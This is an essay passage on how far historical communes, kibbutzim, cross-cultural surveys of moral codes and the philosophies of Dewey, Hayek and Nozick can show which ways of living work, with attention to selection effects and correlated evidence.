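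The failure counts against Owen's claim that his principles would work for all persons and circumstances. It is weaker evidence against common property, because the town's previous owners, the Harmonists, had practised it there for ten years and prospered. They were German Protestants who had taken up celibacy and obeyed a single religious leader. They sold Owen the buildings and the cleared land, so poor soil can't explain why his community collapsed, though the difference in faith, discipline or leadership might. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, where their community lasted until 1905. It ended because celibacy had left it with hardly any members, so its end isn't evidence about whether they were content.

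### Why religious communes lasted longer

Later researchers compared many communes instead of arguing from one or two. In *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, most from the nineteenth century, and found that religious ones were more likely than secular ones to survive at every stage of their existence. In an earlier count of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones.

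One explanation is that religious communes asked more of their members. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, listed the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed, such as giving up meat, alcohol, private possessions or sex. They were testing the theory that such rules act as a costly signal. According to this theory, the rules deter people who only want free meals but not believers, so the members who remain can trust each other to do their share. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these demands as secular ones. Religious communes with more demands lasted longer, even after allowing for size, income and date of founding. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no difference.

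If demanding rules work by keeping less devoted people out, the founders created a selection effect on purpose. A strict commune's survival is then evidence about unusually devoted people, and imposing its rules on everyone else would not make others devoted. But the rules may also have strengthened the commitment of those who followed them, or a commune that lasted for decades may have had more time to add rules and leave records of them. Eighty-three communes are too few to separate these possibilities. Demanding rules did not help secular groups, which fits some newer evidence. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 such groups, including four American student fraternities with demanding requirements, and concluded that the demands did not explain trust among them.

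In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), the sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker doubted that religion itself made communes last. They took 550 communes from a 1995 directory and established what had happened to 454 of them by 2000. Eighty-five had disbanded. Religious communes had again survived more often than the others, at 86 percent compared with 78 percent. But once the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving of those that didn't.

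They conclude that almost all earlier researchers were wrong about religion, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. Missing data cut the final analysis to 233 communes. Its best estimate still gave religious communes nearly 50 percent better odds of surviving, though with so few cases this could be chance. Adjusting for a commune's age may also hide part of religion's effect, since communes get old only by surviving. The directory left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Protestant group, which are among the most durable religious communities. Most of the 96 communes the researchers could not trace had probably folded. If all 96 had, a third of the original 550 disbanded in five years, rather than the 19 percent reported.

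Even a firm result about survival would not show whether life in these communes was good. Bader and colleagues make this point, and their survey replies support it. One Californian commune folded because someone sold the land under it, and another because its key members had family duties elsewhere. Neither was necessarily a bad place to live. A commune might also last for reasons other than the quality of life in it. Bader and colleagues cite an argument by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge which suggests that religious communes outlast others partly because nobody can test what they offer. Members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promises, but a religious commune promises a reward after death, so its members never discover that the promise has failed.

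The fact that members stayed is better evidence here than it was among Mill's Mormons, because the 1995 directory listed only groups that let people leave. But some members may have stayed because they had nowhere better to go or too much to lose.

### Equal shares in the kibbutz

The kibbutzim provide a longer and better documented trial than New Harmony. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all of them gave every member an equal share of the community's income, whatever their job or ability. Most date from the 1930s and 1940s, so by the 1980s they had raised the second generation that Mill's argument required.

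In *The Limits of Equality*, the economist Abramitzky (2007) suggests thinking of a kibbutz as a form of insurance. The founders were mostly young immigrants who shared a socialist ideology and could not yet know which of them would be strong, skilled or ill. Equal sharing protected them against bad luck. Once people knew their abilities, the most productive had a reason to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. Kibbutzim made leaving expensive by holding all property in common, so a member who left gave up any claim to the house, the factory and the swimming pool.

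A simple version of his model shows when this is enough. Suppose half the members could earn 100 a year outside and the other half only 60, and that the common property adds 10 for each member. Equal shares come to 90, so the high earners gain 10 by leaving. The kibbutz can keep them only by paying them 100, which leaves 80 for everyone else. If the common property added 20 or more, equal shares would reach at least 100 and nobody would earn more by leaving. In general, equal sharing is stable when the common wealth per member is at least half the gap between high and low earnings. Richer kibbutzim should therefore stay more equal and lose fewer people, and those who leave should be the more productive members.

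More than 20 percent of members left their kibbutz between 1983 and 1995, according to census records. As predicted, those who left were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed. Abramitzky's *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* adds that people who joined from outside had been earning less than comparable people who did not join. Kibbutzim tried to limit this by putting applicants through long trial periods, according to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*.

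Abramitzky used a debt crisis to test whether wealth kept kibbutzim equal. Until the mid-1980s, the kibbutzim guaranteed each other's debts and kept to similar living standards. Many had borrowed heavily while inflation was making loans easy to repay. In 1985 the Israeli government introduced a programme to stop inflation, which linked loans to prices and brought very high interest rates. Some kibbutzim were left with enormous debts and others with manageable ones, depending largely on when they had happened to borrow. A later settlement with the banks and the government ended the mutual guarantee, so each kibbutz had to rely on its own resources.

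Abramitzky then compared 184 kibbutzim and found that those with more wealth after the crisis stayed more equal. For a typical kibbutz, an increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised the chance of keeping full equal sharing from about 14 to 26 percent, and lowered the chance of moving to the least equal system from 57 to 36 percent. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also stayed more equal, but ideology explained less of the variation than wealth did and had no clear effect on how many people left.

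This is a good answer to Mill's claim that societies which differ in one thing must differ in everything that matters. The kibbutzim began with nearly the same rules, and a change in government policy left some with heavier debts than others for reasons that had little to do with their views on equality. But the debts were not random, because kibbutzim had borrowed partly to enlarge family apartments so that children could sleep at home. If the less collectively minded kibbutzim borrowed most, they would have ended up both poorer and more willing to give up equal pay, even if debt had no effect on that willingness. Abramitzky's measures of ideology allow for some of this, though votes for socialist parties are a rough guide to people's views on equal pay within their own kibbutz.

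The kibbutzim also tested several of Mill's predictions. He was right that comrades would put pressure on the lazy. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the atmosphere in the dining hall that evening made him leave the next morning. The kibbutzim gave less support to Mill's hope that a communist education might make people fit for communism. Their schools taught collective values from infancy, yet people born on a kibbutz were less committed than the founders, who had chosen the life as adults.

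Nearly all kibbutzim had survived as communities by 2004, but only about 15 percent still shared income equally, the arrangement that had made them famous. Someone who measured success by survival would have to count a kibbutz that had stopped sharing income equally as a success for communal living but a failure for equal pay.

The departures also don't show that everyone who had tried equality rejected it. The people who left were those who stood to gain most from unequal pay, while some of those who stayed may have been unable to afford to go. The founders had agreed to share before any of them knew who would be the high earners, whereas their successors knew this when they left. Someone who thinks fair terms are those people would accept before learning their own advantages could argue that the founders were better placed to judge, and that the later departures show only how hard such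 terms are to keep.

### A narrower comparison

Where children sleep is easier to compare than a whole economic system. The study of communal sleeping by Sagi and colleagues comes close to Mill's Method of Difference, because the two groups of kibbutzim were so alike and their infants had been through similar events in early life. But the study included only 48 infants, so the gap of 32 percentage points in secure attachment is uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 points.

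Mill would have asked why some of these kibbutzim still had communal sleeping when the others had stopped. If the reason was mainly a shortage of money, as the researchers believed, the shortage itself may have affected mothers and babies. Daytime care was of similar quality in the two groups, which counts against this possibility but does not rule it out. The infants had not volunteered, so the study avoids one kind of selection that affects every commune of adults. Their parents, however, had chosen to live on a kibbutz and to stay there.

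The result of such a close comparison applies only to a narrow question. Some people have argued in custody disputes that a young child should not spend nights away from the parent he or she mostly lives with. *Attachment Goes to Court* (2021), a review of attachment research for use in such cases, accepts that the kibbutz findings are important but warns against using them to support this argument. The kibbutz babies spent their nights in the care of watchwomen they hardly knew, whereas a child who stays with a separated father is with someone familiar.

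## Counting cultures as separate cases, from 1888

Nobody can learn much about people in general from forty-eight infants in one country. An obvious remedy is to compare as many societies as possible. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper to the Anthropological Institute in London that compared the marriage and family customs of about 350 peoples. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), he called the work "social arithmetic" and hoped it would win over physicists and biologists who doubted that anthropology could be a science.

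He started with a custom he found comic. Among 66 of the peoples, a husband or wife and their in-laws would not look at or speak to each other. In one North American lodge, an old couple covered their heads with blankets until their son-in-law had reached his own part of the room. Tylor then looked for customs that tend to occur together, which he called adhesions. More than thirty peoples named a father after his child, as when the Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Moffat "father of Mary". Among 22 of these peoples, husbands also lived with their wives' families, where Tylor expected only 11 by chance. The chance figure depends on how common each custom is. If husbands live with their wives' families among a third of all peoples, then they will also do so among about a third of the peoples who name fathers after children, even if neither custom affects the other.

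Tylor concluded that such customs had causes that operate on people everywhere. He thought families avoided a son-in-law because he had moved in with them as a stranger. In Australia, however, men avoided their mothers-in-law but took their wives home with them, so Tylor inferred that Australian husbands must once have lived with their wives' families. He asked the ethnographer Alfred Howitt to look for traces of this. Howitt sent him an account of Queensland men who joined their wives' people and would fight their own fathers on their behalf. This fit Tylor's prediction, though he had told Howitt what he hoped to find.

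Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, was at the meeting, and his comments appeared with the paper as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. He asked how far the 350 peoples were independent cases. If some had borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from a common ancestor, Tylor would have counted several copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

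Tylor knew that customs spread. The writer Andrew Lang recalled, in *Edward Burnett Tylor*, that an earlier book of Tylor's had dealt throughout with how much people had borrowed and how much they had invented for themselves. But Tylor's tables counted every people once, regardless of its history. If each people on his list had three near-copies elsewhere on it, his 22 coincidences would amount to five or six independent cases, where chance would give nearly three. The customs would still occur together twice as often as expected, but a surplus of two or three cases could easily be luck.

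Galton's question matters just as much when people argue from moral agreement. If 350 peoples condemn theft, their agreement is impressive evidence if each found out separately what happens when nobody's goods are safe, but weaker evidence if they all learned the rule from a few ancestors.

### What a hundred correlated cases are worth

Suppose a researcher averages reports from *n* societies. Each report is equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If the reports were independent, the variance of the average, a measure of its likely error, would be the variance of a single report divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because each report shares some of its error with the *n* − 1 others. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the effective sample size:

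n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 100 societies are worth | 1,000 societies are worth | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | about 50 | about 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | about 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 | 2 |

The ceiling exists because averaging cancels the errors specific to each society but not the errors they share. In the formula, the denominator is greater than *n*ρ unless the reports are identical, so the result stays below 1/ρ however many societies the researcher adds.

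A correlation of 0.1 between societies' views is enough to make a hundred societies count as only nine independent cases. Suppose each society has some chance of copying its view from a single source and otherwise forms its own. Two societies share a source only if both copied, so the correlation between them is the square of that chance. A chance of a little under one in three therefore gives a correlation of 0.1. Any influence that reaches every society can have this effect, whether it is a world religion or, nowadays, an AI assistant.

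The formula assumes that every pair of societies is equally correlated, which is never quite true. A hundred societies from ten unrelated families, with ten identical members in each, are worth ten cases. Another thousand members of the same families would add nothing, but one society from an eleventh unrelated family would add a whole case. So the ceiling holds only if the new societies are as closely related to the old ones as the old ones are to each other, and a researcher gains most by finding unrelated societies.

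The formula applies to averages, not to universal claims. One well-documented exception refutes the claim that every society condemns theft, however many societies do condemn it. ρ has to be estimated separately for each custom, since two peoples may share a religion but have developed their fishing rules independently. Confounding can remain even with a hundred independent cases.

### Spacing societies and counting origins

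One remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. In 1969 the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White published the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies, each chosen to represent a different cluster of similar or neighbouring ones. They found that societies in the sample still resembled one another in patches of about three to ten, depending on whether they looked at language, economy, politics or descent. By a crude rule of thumb, which divides 186 by the square root of the patch size, the sample was equivalent to between 59 and 107 independent societies.

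Choosing cultures that are far apart works best for guarding against borrowing between neighbours, and less well where missionaries, empires or long migrations have carried the same customs thousands of miles.

Since the 1990s, researchers have also borrowed a method from evolutionary biology. They arrange societies on a family tree, usually based on language similarities, and work back from present customs to what their ancestors probably did. They can then count how often a custom arose instead of how many societies have it now. Suppose thirty peoples who speak related languages all avoid their in-laws. If their common ancestors did so too, the custom may have arisen only once and been inherited by all thirty. But if it arose separately on five branches, each time after husbands had begun living with their wives' families, Tylor has five cases in his favour.

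These trees also have weaknesses. A conquered people may take over a new language and keep its old marriage rules, or borrow rules from neighbours whose language is unrelated. Linguists can't trace most language families back more than several thousand years, so two peoples on separate trees may have a common ancestor whose customs both inherited.

Counting only independent origins can also leave out evidence. A people that borrowed a custom five hundred years ago has since lived with it for some twenty generations. If its members could have dropped the custom and saw what happened to neighbours without it, the fact that they kept it is some evidence that it suited them. Origins matter most for a theory about why customs arise, like Tylor's, but someone who wants to know whether a custom is worth having should also count these later trials.

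### Sixty societies on cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse make the most ambitious recent claim of worldwide moral agreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They think morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation. Using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property.

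They tested this on an existing sample of 60 societies, drawn at random within each region of the world partly to reduce Galton's problem. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of ethnography written about it, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers searched these records for passages about ethics and found 3,460 paragraphs. Two researchers read every paragraph, and a third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They recorded whether the people described treated each behaviour as good or bad, and settled disagreements by discussion.

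In 961 of 962 observations, people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of anyone. Curry told Quartz that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (*The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*).

That is more than he and his colleagues found. The 962 observations are paragraphs, and many describe the same society. Counting each value once per society leaves 264 cases of approval, or an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society. Respect for property turned up in 54 societies and help for relatives in 47, but the division of disputed goods in only 9. The researchers found just one value each for the Somali and the Khasi. Curry and colleagues reasonably answer that ethnographers had not set out to record these values, and they found more of them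 in societies with more paragraphs. But missing records aren't evidence of agreement. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods, lists such missing data among the general weaknesses of research that codes old ethnographies.

Nine societies are too few to show that approval is universal, even if they are fully independent. If one society in twenty disapproved of dividing disputed goods, a random sample of nine would include a disapproving society only 37 percent of the time. A sample of sixty would do so 95 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 54 societies that respected property would provide less evidence than nine independent ones.

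Nobody can estimate the right correlation from these results, because that requires societies to differ, and on this evidence they hardly do. Curry and colleagues accept that their sample does not completely solve Galton's problem. Of the eleven societies in their Circum-Mediterranean region, for example, the Hausa, Kanuri, Kurds, Libyan Bedouin, Shluh, Somali and Wolof are mostly Muslim, and the Amhara, Highland Scots, Saami and Serbs are mostly Christian. Both religions forbid theft and teach people to honour their parents, so on those points the eleven societies may amount to little more than two separate cases, and the two religions are related.

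The ethnographers may be another shared source. The coders counted any mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, and words like "brave" already imply praise. If villagers had despised a warrior for running at the enemy, the ethnographer might have called him reckless. But anthropologists have rarely hesitated to report moral codes that would surprise readers at home, and describing a people who thought it shameful to help their own relatives would have helped an anthropologist's career. Nobody seems to have found such a people among these 60 societies, which is decent evidence that they are rare, whatever the effective sample size.

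In a follow-up, *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed terms for each virtue and its opposite, then added more from colleagues and a database of related words. They had to leave out "own", for instance, because it occurs in phrases like "her own family" as well as in discussions of property. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, and their machine coding broadly matched the earlier hand coding. They also found small differences between regions and between societies that get their food in different ways.

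The larger study is a useful check on whether human coders saw what they hoped to see, but a much weaker one on whether the societies are independent cases. The 196 extra societies came from the same archive, whose authors wrote within the same scholarly tradition, and the researchers did not select them to be far apart. If the correlation between societies were 0.1, going from 60 societies to 256 would raise the effective sample size only from 8.7 to 9.7.

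### What critics say the agreement leaves out

*Current Anthropology* printed several replies alongside the 2019 article. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, where cooperation seems irrelevant. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, also faults the theory for neglecting disgust. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to rules that leave people worse off, such as India's ban on killing cows, a ban they blame for overgrazing and hunger.

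Curry and colleagues replied that many such rules may turn out to be about cooperation. Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family, for example, and people may condemn adultery because it breaks an agreement. They explained the Chuuk thief similarly, as a case where respect for property gave way to respect for toughness. Some of these explanations are plausible, but they are so easy to produce that they support Bloom's other complaint, that it is hard to tell what would refute the theory.

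The philosopher David Wong made the criticism that matters most to anyone choosing how to live, which is that people who accept the same values may disagree about which should come first. Confucius thought that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi thought that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and justice. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently, but they could not measure this. Most experiments in living are about such rankings. The founders of the kibbutzim and their critics agreed that people should care for their children and be loyal to their community, but disagreed about where the children should sleep.

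### Descent, human nature and similar circumstances

If nearly all societies approve of helping relatives, their common ancestors may have passed the rule down by teaching, or evolution may have given people everywhere a tendency to favour their kin. If the rule was taught, some groups should have lost it during long isolation, and children should learn it only if someone teaches them, whereas an evolved tendency should keep reappearing even without teaching. Curry and colleagues expect both biology and culture to play a part, but a survey of adult moral codes can't separate the two.

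Unrelated societies may also reach similar rules because they face similar conditions. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everyone. He also compared neighbouring societies, which probably share much of their history, so history is less likely to explain the differences between them. Enke describes his evidence that trade caused the difference as tentative. If trade did cause it, two trading peoples on different continents could reach the same moral view without copying each other.

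A tendency that everyone is born with is a shared source of agreement, even though societies don't borrow it from their neighbours. Natural selection favours tendencies that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those tendencies made anyone happy or led to fair treatment of outsiders. If evolution would have made all 60 societies favour their relatives anyway, their agreement is evidence about human psychology and adds little to the case that favouring relatives is right.

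Shared human nature makes people's moral opinions less independent. It is more helpful when we compare how their lives go, because it can make the results of their experiments in living easier to apply to others.

None of the 962 observations includes such a result. Coders noted what people praised, not whether people who followed a rule were healthier or more contented than people who lived differently. In answering Wong, Curry and colleagues separate morally good ways of living from fulfilling ones. Widespread praise for obedience to superiors may show that obedience keeps the peace, or only that superiors have a large say in what people praise. The evidence about property is similarly limited. Curry and colleagues mention that societies differed over who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholding society that condemned theft would have counted as another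 case in favour of respecting property, regardless of what its slaves thought about being owned.

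## From Dewey to Nozick: testing values and spreading the results, 1890s to 1974

A survey of what societies praise can supply ideas about how to live, but those ideas still need testing. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) built his ethics around such tests. He treated customs and moral rules as hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and asking whether they are satisfied with the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that he had stopped looking for a supreme moral principle and wanted a method for improving the judgements people already make.

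### Values as hypotheses

Dewey separates liking something from judging that it is worth liking. A child who sees an ice cream and shouts "goody!" has only expressed a liking. A woman who keeps getting stomach aches after eating ice cream has a reason to judge whether it is worth eating. She could give it up, take a pill with it or switch to a lactose-free kind. If she decides that switching would be best, she is predicting that it will have certain results and that she will be glad of them once she has experienced them and thought them over. She then tests the prediction by switching. She needs to think the results over because simply enjoying the new ice cream isn't enough, since she enjoyed the original too. For Dewey, enjoyment is a sign that something is good, but later consequences can show that the sign was misleading.

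Critics usually object that this tests only means. Trying different ice creams may teach the woman how to avoid a stomach ache, but not whether comfort matters more than pleasure. Dewey answered that people don't fully know what an end is worth until they learn what it takes to reach it and what else it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, and her balance is poor. She looks for another way across, then decides that she doesn't want to go to the lake after all. She never tested her wish to avoid a fall, and critics say that judging any outcome requires some such value. Dewey agreed that people take some values for granted in every decision, but he thought they could test those values on another occasion.

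### The public kitchen at Hull House

In the 1890s Dewey regularly visited Hull House, a settlement in a poor immigrant district of Chicago where educated residents lived among the people they hoped to help. In *Some Early Undertakings at Hull House*, a chapter of *Twenty Years at Hull House* (1910), its co-founder Jane Addams describes how one project there changed its purpose.

The residents had investigated carefully and found that women in the neighbourhood finished trousers for five to nine cents a dozen pairs. In the busy season these women had no time to cook, so they heated up canned food or gave their children a few pennies to buy lunch at a candy shop. To help these families eat better, the residents decided to open a public kitchen like one in Boston, which cooked cheap cuts of meat slowly to make them appetising as well as nourishing. One resident went there to train. In Dewey's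 terms, they predicted that if good food was cheap and ready to eat, the neighbours would buy it and be glad they had.

Local factories bought the soups and stews in growing quantities, but few households did. Addams admits that the residents had not accounted for the different tastes of the many nationalities living nearby. One woman granted that the food was nutritious, but said she liked to eat "what she'd ruther".

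The kitchen, which became a coffee house, shared a building with a gymnasium. Until then, the neighbours could hold weddings and christenings only in saloon halls, where the rent was low but the owner expected guests to spend freely at the bar. Many respectable parties ended in disorder. Now people could dance in the gymnasium and have refreshments downstairs. Although one man said the coffee house would be a nice place to sit all day if only it served beer, it gradually became a social centre.

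After the disappointing sales, the residents changed their end as well as their means, because they had come to see a safe place to celebrate as worth providing. They could have changed only their means, by cooking what Italian families cooked at home. They could also have changed their view of the problem, since women who sewed all day for very little pay perhaps needed higher wages more than better food. Hull House did later campaign for factory laws.

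Addams still thought the neighbourhood needed better food but found that it wasn't ready for it, so the trial did not show that good parties matter more than good food. Popular acceptance is a weak test by itself, because people accepted the saloons too. The better argument for the coffee house is that families could hold a wedding there without anyone profiting from getting the guests drunk. Addams gives no figures on how much difference this made.

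Dewey's method works only for people who let failure count against their ideals. At a congress of co-operators at Hull House in 1893, one old campaigner said that "principles which may have failed over and over again" were as sound as the law of gravitation, so no experiment could have taught him anything about them.

Dewey thought that evidence about conduct comes from three independent sources: regret by the person who acted, complaints from those affected, and disapproval from onlookers. He thought none of them was automatically right, since a complaint can be unreasonable and a regret can come from an old habit. They are useful together because they reveal different faults. At Hull House, the residents expected their stew to be a success, and only the neighbours could tell them what was wrong with it. But the three sources are less independent when everyone has grown up with the same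 custom. A husband who enjoys being obeyed, a wife who is content to obey and a neighbour who approves may all have learned their attitudes from the same sermons.

### Oklahoma's ice

Addams could see for herself how her kitchen was doing, but it is harder to learn from an experiment when it is a law and the people who might copy it live far away.

In 1925 Oklahoma made it an offence to manufacture ice for sale without a licence, which officials could refuse if existing suppliers met the need. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested half a million dollars in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann began building a rival plant without one, the company sued to stop him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann by six votes to two in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

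Louis Brandeis wrote the dissent deep in the Depression, which many people blamed on unbridled competition. He said that nobody knew whether limiting competition was a sound remedy, and that it might bring evils worse than the disease. He took this ignorance as a reason to let people find out. He recalled that many men then living had grown up saying "as impossible as flying", and he praised a federal system in which "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory".

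Brandeis's experimenter is therefore a state, acting through its legislature. He says the rest of the country runs no risk, but everyone in the state does, including people who voted against the law and people like Liebmann, whose business it would have closed. The law succeeds if it solves the problem that prompted it, which here meant giving people a reliable supply of ice at a reasonable price. The majority replied that calling a law experimental does not excuse it, because a state may not give up certain essentials of liberty for the sake of experiments. The Court has never overruled the decision, but later rulings that give legislatures broad authority have effectively superseded it, according to *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, an overview of the case.

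Oklahoma was also stopping one experiment to run another. If Liebmann had opened his plant, ice buyers could have seen whether competition lowered prices. Without him, they could compare Oklahoma only with other states, which differed in other ways. The majority pointed out that households with gas or electricity could already buy a machine to make their own ice, so prices might have fallen with or without the law.

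Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators in five more states introduced bills. They may have studied Oklahoma's four years of results or simply liked the idea, and the number of copies doesn't show which. Legislators who learn from results should adopt laws that worked elsewhere and reject those that failed, whereas imitators would copy both. The Arkansas law was not much of a second trial, because a state court struck down the part that let officials turn away new ice makers.

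Copying a neighbour or a political ally can be reasonable, because neighbours face similar conditions and allies have similar goals. But a legislature that looks only at states run by its own party ignores the results from about half the states, which Brandeis saw as laboratories for policy.

### One person in a million

Mill's case for experiments in living needed the premise that nobody can identify the useful experimenters in advance, but he left it mostly unstated. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made this premise his main argument. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education also included in his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, he says the case for freedom rests chiefly on the unavoidable ignorance of everyone, even the wisest.

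Suppose only one person in a million would discover a better way of living. A ministry that picked a thousand people at random and let them experiment would have a 0.1 percent chance of including her. Even if it were fifty times better than chance at spotting such people, it would have only a 5 percent chance. Giving everyone the freedom to experiment would be certain to include her. Hayek concludes that a freedom which one person in a million will use may benefit the majority more than any freedom that everybody uses.

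My arithmetic would be unfair to the ministry if one of the other 999,999 people used the same freedom to do something disastrous.

Hayek accepts that people often abuse freedom, but defends it because he believes it will do more good than harm. This is plausible when failures are small and others can decline to copy them, but less so when one person's failure can ruin many others. He acknowledges that some individuals and groups will meet with misfortune although they are as deserving as those who prosper, and that even the majority may suffer a serious setback.

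Hayek thinks that intellectuals overrate free discussion compared with free action. He argues that people have new ideas to discuss only after someone has done something in a new way. Others then see the result, and sometimes discover that they want something they could not have described beforehand.

Hayek also gives a harsher account of success, in which the decline of groups with the "wrong" beliefs ultimately determines what is good or bad, and the aims of successful groups tend to become everyone's. But a group can decline for reasons that have little to do with how good its life was, as the celibate Harmonists did, and a slaveholding people can outlast gentler neighbours by conquering them. Hayek himself warns against concluding what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved. He may be right if he is only describing how values spread, but then their spread gives us little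 reason to trust them.

In his argument from ignorance, Hayek writes that if we knew how people would use their freedom, the case for it would largely disappear. Econlib (2017) objects that the case would still be strong. Mill would have agreed, since he valued individuality for its own sake as well as for what it teaches.

### Designing and filtering

The American philosopher Robert Nozick applied a similar argument to whole communities in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and finds it incredible that one kind of society would be best for all of them. He also doubts that anyone could work out what such a society would be just by thinking, even if one existed. To illustrate this, he asks the reader to imagine cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time.

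Nozick calls that approach a design device. He prefers a filter device, which starts with many candidates and eliminates most of them. In his framework, any group may found any kind of community, as long as nobody has to join. People try these communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities collapse, while others attract members and imitators. A central authority stops communities from attacking each other and protects their members' right to leave, but a community may be communist or ban books if its members accept this.

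Filtering requires less knowledge than designing, because people can often recognise a bad arrangement without being able to describe a perfect one. The filter can also become stricter, as people who have seen something better reject what they would once have tolerated. And people can retry a failed arrangement when conditions change, whereas a discarded mutation can't easily be recovered in biological evolution. But filtering can only select from the arrangements people try, so if all the founders draw on the same few ideas, even the best surviving community may be a bad one.

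Nozick expects the founders of these communities to include "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints". Those who join them suffer most if a community fails, and a community succeeds by attracting and keeping willing members. More cautious people can wait to see how it turns out before joining. He insists that people must try out the ideas, not just simulate them on a computer. He concedes that real communities would fall short of his model, because moving is expensive, information is hard to get and some communities would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

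### What leaving and staying show

Nozick's filter relies on people leaving communities that serve them badly. Suppose a woman's present life is worth 60 to her on some scale, life in another community would be worth 70, and by moving she would lose friends, work and savings worth 15. She stays. This shows only that she doesn't expect life elsewhere to be more than 15 better, but anyone who judges the community by its membership will count her in its favour. If she had left, we could infer that she did expect it to be more than 15 better. We therefore learn more from departures, and less from continued membership, when people have more to lose by leaving.

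Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery claimed that slaves lived better than wage workers in the North. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers in the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson* that slaves kept escaping to the North, but no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Runaways risked terrible punishment, so each escape was strong evidence of what that person thought of slavery, and the fact that most slaves never escaped is hardly evidence that they were content.

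Few cases are so clear, because people who leave know the place they are leaving but may have only rumours about where they are going. Staying away when they could easily return is therefore more informative than leaving. People may also leave a good community to look after a sick parent or, like many of the kibbutz members who left, to earn more elsewhere.

Nozick sees that "leave if you don't like it" is a poor answer to someone who has spent half a lifetime in a community that then changes its rules. He suggests that people could insist, before joining, on a contract that would compensate them for such changes and so help them pay to move out. This would help people who foresee the problem and have enough bargaining power to get the contract, but it would do less for someone who joined out of desperation. He leaves open what members owe a community that has paid for their training.

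### Children, money and popularity

Children don't agree to join the communities they grow up in. Nozick says that they must somehow learn what other communities exist, but he recognises that strict parents may not want them to hear about a town of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He leaves this problem unsolved too. Children never choose their upbringing in any society, as a defender of the framework can point out, but a child who has learned only one community's language and trade will find it harder to leave as an adult. Dewey put his hopes in schools that teach children to think critically and experiment, though a strict religious community would say that such schooling is biased against its way of life from the start.

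Rich people can afford more experiments than poor people, and Hayek welcomed this. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he argues that the rich, by buying new things first, pay for trials that later benefit the poor. The argument fits refrigerators, which became cheap, but is less convincing for a way of life that succeeds because the people leading it have money. Addams saw that even in the most wretched tenement, the Hull House residents would have felt secure against illness and old age in a way their neighbours never could. Living there would therefore have given them poor evidence of what it was like to be trapped there.

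People without money can experiment if someone else takes on part of the risk. During a strike at a Chicago shoe factory, the first women to give in were those who paid for board and feared eviction. One of the women suggested starting their own boarding club. In May 1891 they rented two apartments, and Hull House supplied the furniture and the first month's rent. After three years the Jane Club, as it was called, had six apartments and fifty members. The head of the federal labour department had told them that no co-operative founded and managed by women had ever succeeded. The club showed that women could run one successfully, though not how often they would succeed.

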